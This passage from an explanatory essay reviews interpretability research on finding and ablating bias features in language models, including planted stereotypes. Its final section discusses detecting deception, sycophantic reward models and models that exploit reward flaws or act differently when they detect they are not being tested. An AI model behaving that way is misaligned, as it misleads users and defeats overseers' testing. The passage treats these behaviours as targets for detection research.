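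The result was the opposite for education. The model had to name the level of education a profession requires, and Shan and Mueller compared its answers with official US statistics. Ablating attribution features increased bias by 75.5 per cent, because the model began answering "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Ablating correlation features reduced bias by about 31 per cent. So choosing features by their causal effect is not always better, even on closely related tasks in the same model.

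Shan and Mueller measured gender bias as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's labels and an even split. If a model labels a profession male 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.368, and a reduction of 6.1 per cent would correspond to labelling it male about 89 per cent of the time. In the actual results, most professions didn't change, but a few, including cook and CEO, changed a lot.

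Deleting words doesn't help here, because the stereotype is attached to the word "nurse" and deleting it would remove what the test asks about. But a very simple rule that uses the model's labels for names and chooses labels for professions at random would do well on race and gender. Bias would be close to zero and accuracy on names wouldn't change. The test also needs a measure that a random choice would fail, such as whether the model still uses gender correctly when a text says that a particular nurse is a man.

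Shan and Mueller conclude that keyword-based systems won't reliably remove bias, because the most important features respond to formal and technical language rather than explicit mentions of race or gender. This is a reasonable prediction from reading the features, but they didn't test it with a keyword filter.

### Planting an association

Researchers can be surer of the right answer if they put the association into the model themselves. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) adds an invented word to a language model's vocabulary. It then trains only the vectors for that word, using 500 short paragraphs that express one stereotype, such as that people from a certain country are always late, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

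Islam and colleagues then ask the model the same question about people from the invented country and from a real one, and measure how much each attention head's output directly favours the biased answer. They try to remove the bias either by setting the highest-scoring heads to zero or by adding a direction that steers the model towards unbiased text. They then test the model on stereotypes about real countries, using another language model to rate the answers from 0 to 3. They report that their method reduces stereotypes more than existing methods do and preserves performance on question answering.

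Researchers using this method know the association and its trigger word in advance, but not which heads should carry it. They would know the heads too if the network had been built around a known circuit. Measuring only direct effects could also miss a head that acts through later ones. The method can therefore show that an ablation removed the right behaviour, but not that it did so in the right place.

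Deleting words would also work perfectly on the planted stereotype, because nothing else in the model has changed and the stereotype disappears with the invented word. The test on real countries is harder to pass this way. Replacing "Italy" with "a country" might stop a model from calling Italians reckless drivers, but it would also stop the model from setting a story in Rome, so a good test would measure both effects.

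### Deception, sycophancy and hidden aims

Hua thinks researchers have focused too much on how well they can separate two concepts and too little on which concepts are worth separating. Hua would like researchers to separate doing what a person wants from doing what looks good to that person, and suggests three kinds of experiment. In each, SHIFT should have to outperform simpler methods, preferably by enough to justify training SAEs.

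The first test is to use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception. A sentence such as "I have finished the report" can be true or a lie depending on what happened earlier, so no list of words can identify deception in general. The natural baseline would be an ordinary probe. Hua writes that a better deception probe in one existing experimental setting would be conclusive proof that SHIFT and SAEs are useful for practical tasks. That seems too strong, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on a few datasets but didn't help overall, so one success could easily be an exception.

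Hua next suggests studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model prefers answers that agree with the user, researchers could look for the features responsible and switch them off. Marks and colleagues had already proposed this, but Hua hadn't seen anyone try it when the post came out in 2025.

Whether a word filter would be enough depends on how the sycophancy appears. Suppose a user writes that 17 times 6 is 112 and the answer is "Yes, 112". The answer is sycophantic because it agrees with the user's false claim, not because of any particular word in it. But someone could delete the claim before the reward model scores the conversation, and the model could then no longer reward agreement with it. A harder test would use conversations in which the user's opinion is implied throughout, or in which the answer makes no sense without it.

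The last suggestion is to try SHIFT on Marks's problem of telling apart models that behave identically. Researchers could train one ordinary model and another that exploits flaws in its reward, or that behaves differently when it detects that it is no longer being tested, and show an overseer only inputs on which both behave well. No text filter could expose the difference, so SHIFT would have to be compared with methods that also examine activations. Hua names linear probes and crosscoders. Crosscoders, which are related to SAEs, learn one shared set of features for two models and can show which features differ.

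Like this comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's search for features started from an ordinary model and a misaligned one, but it used prompts on which the two behaved differently. To turn their experiment into Hua's test, someone would have to withhold those prompts and see whether the same 20 features still stood out.
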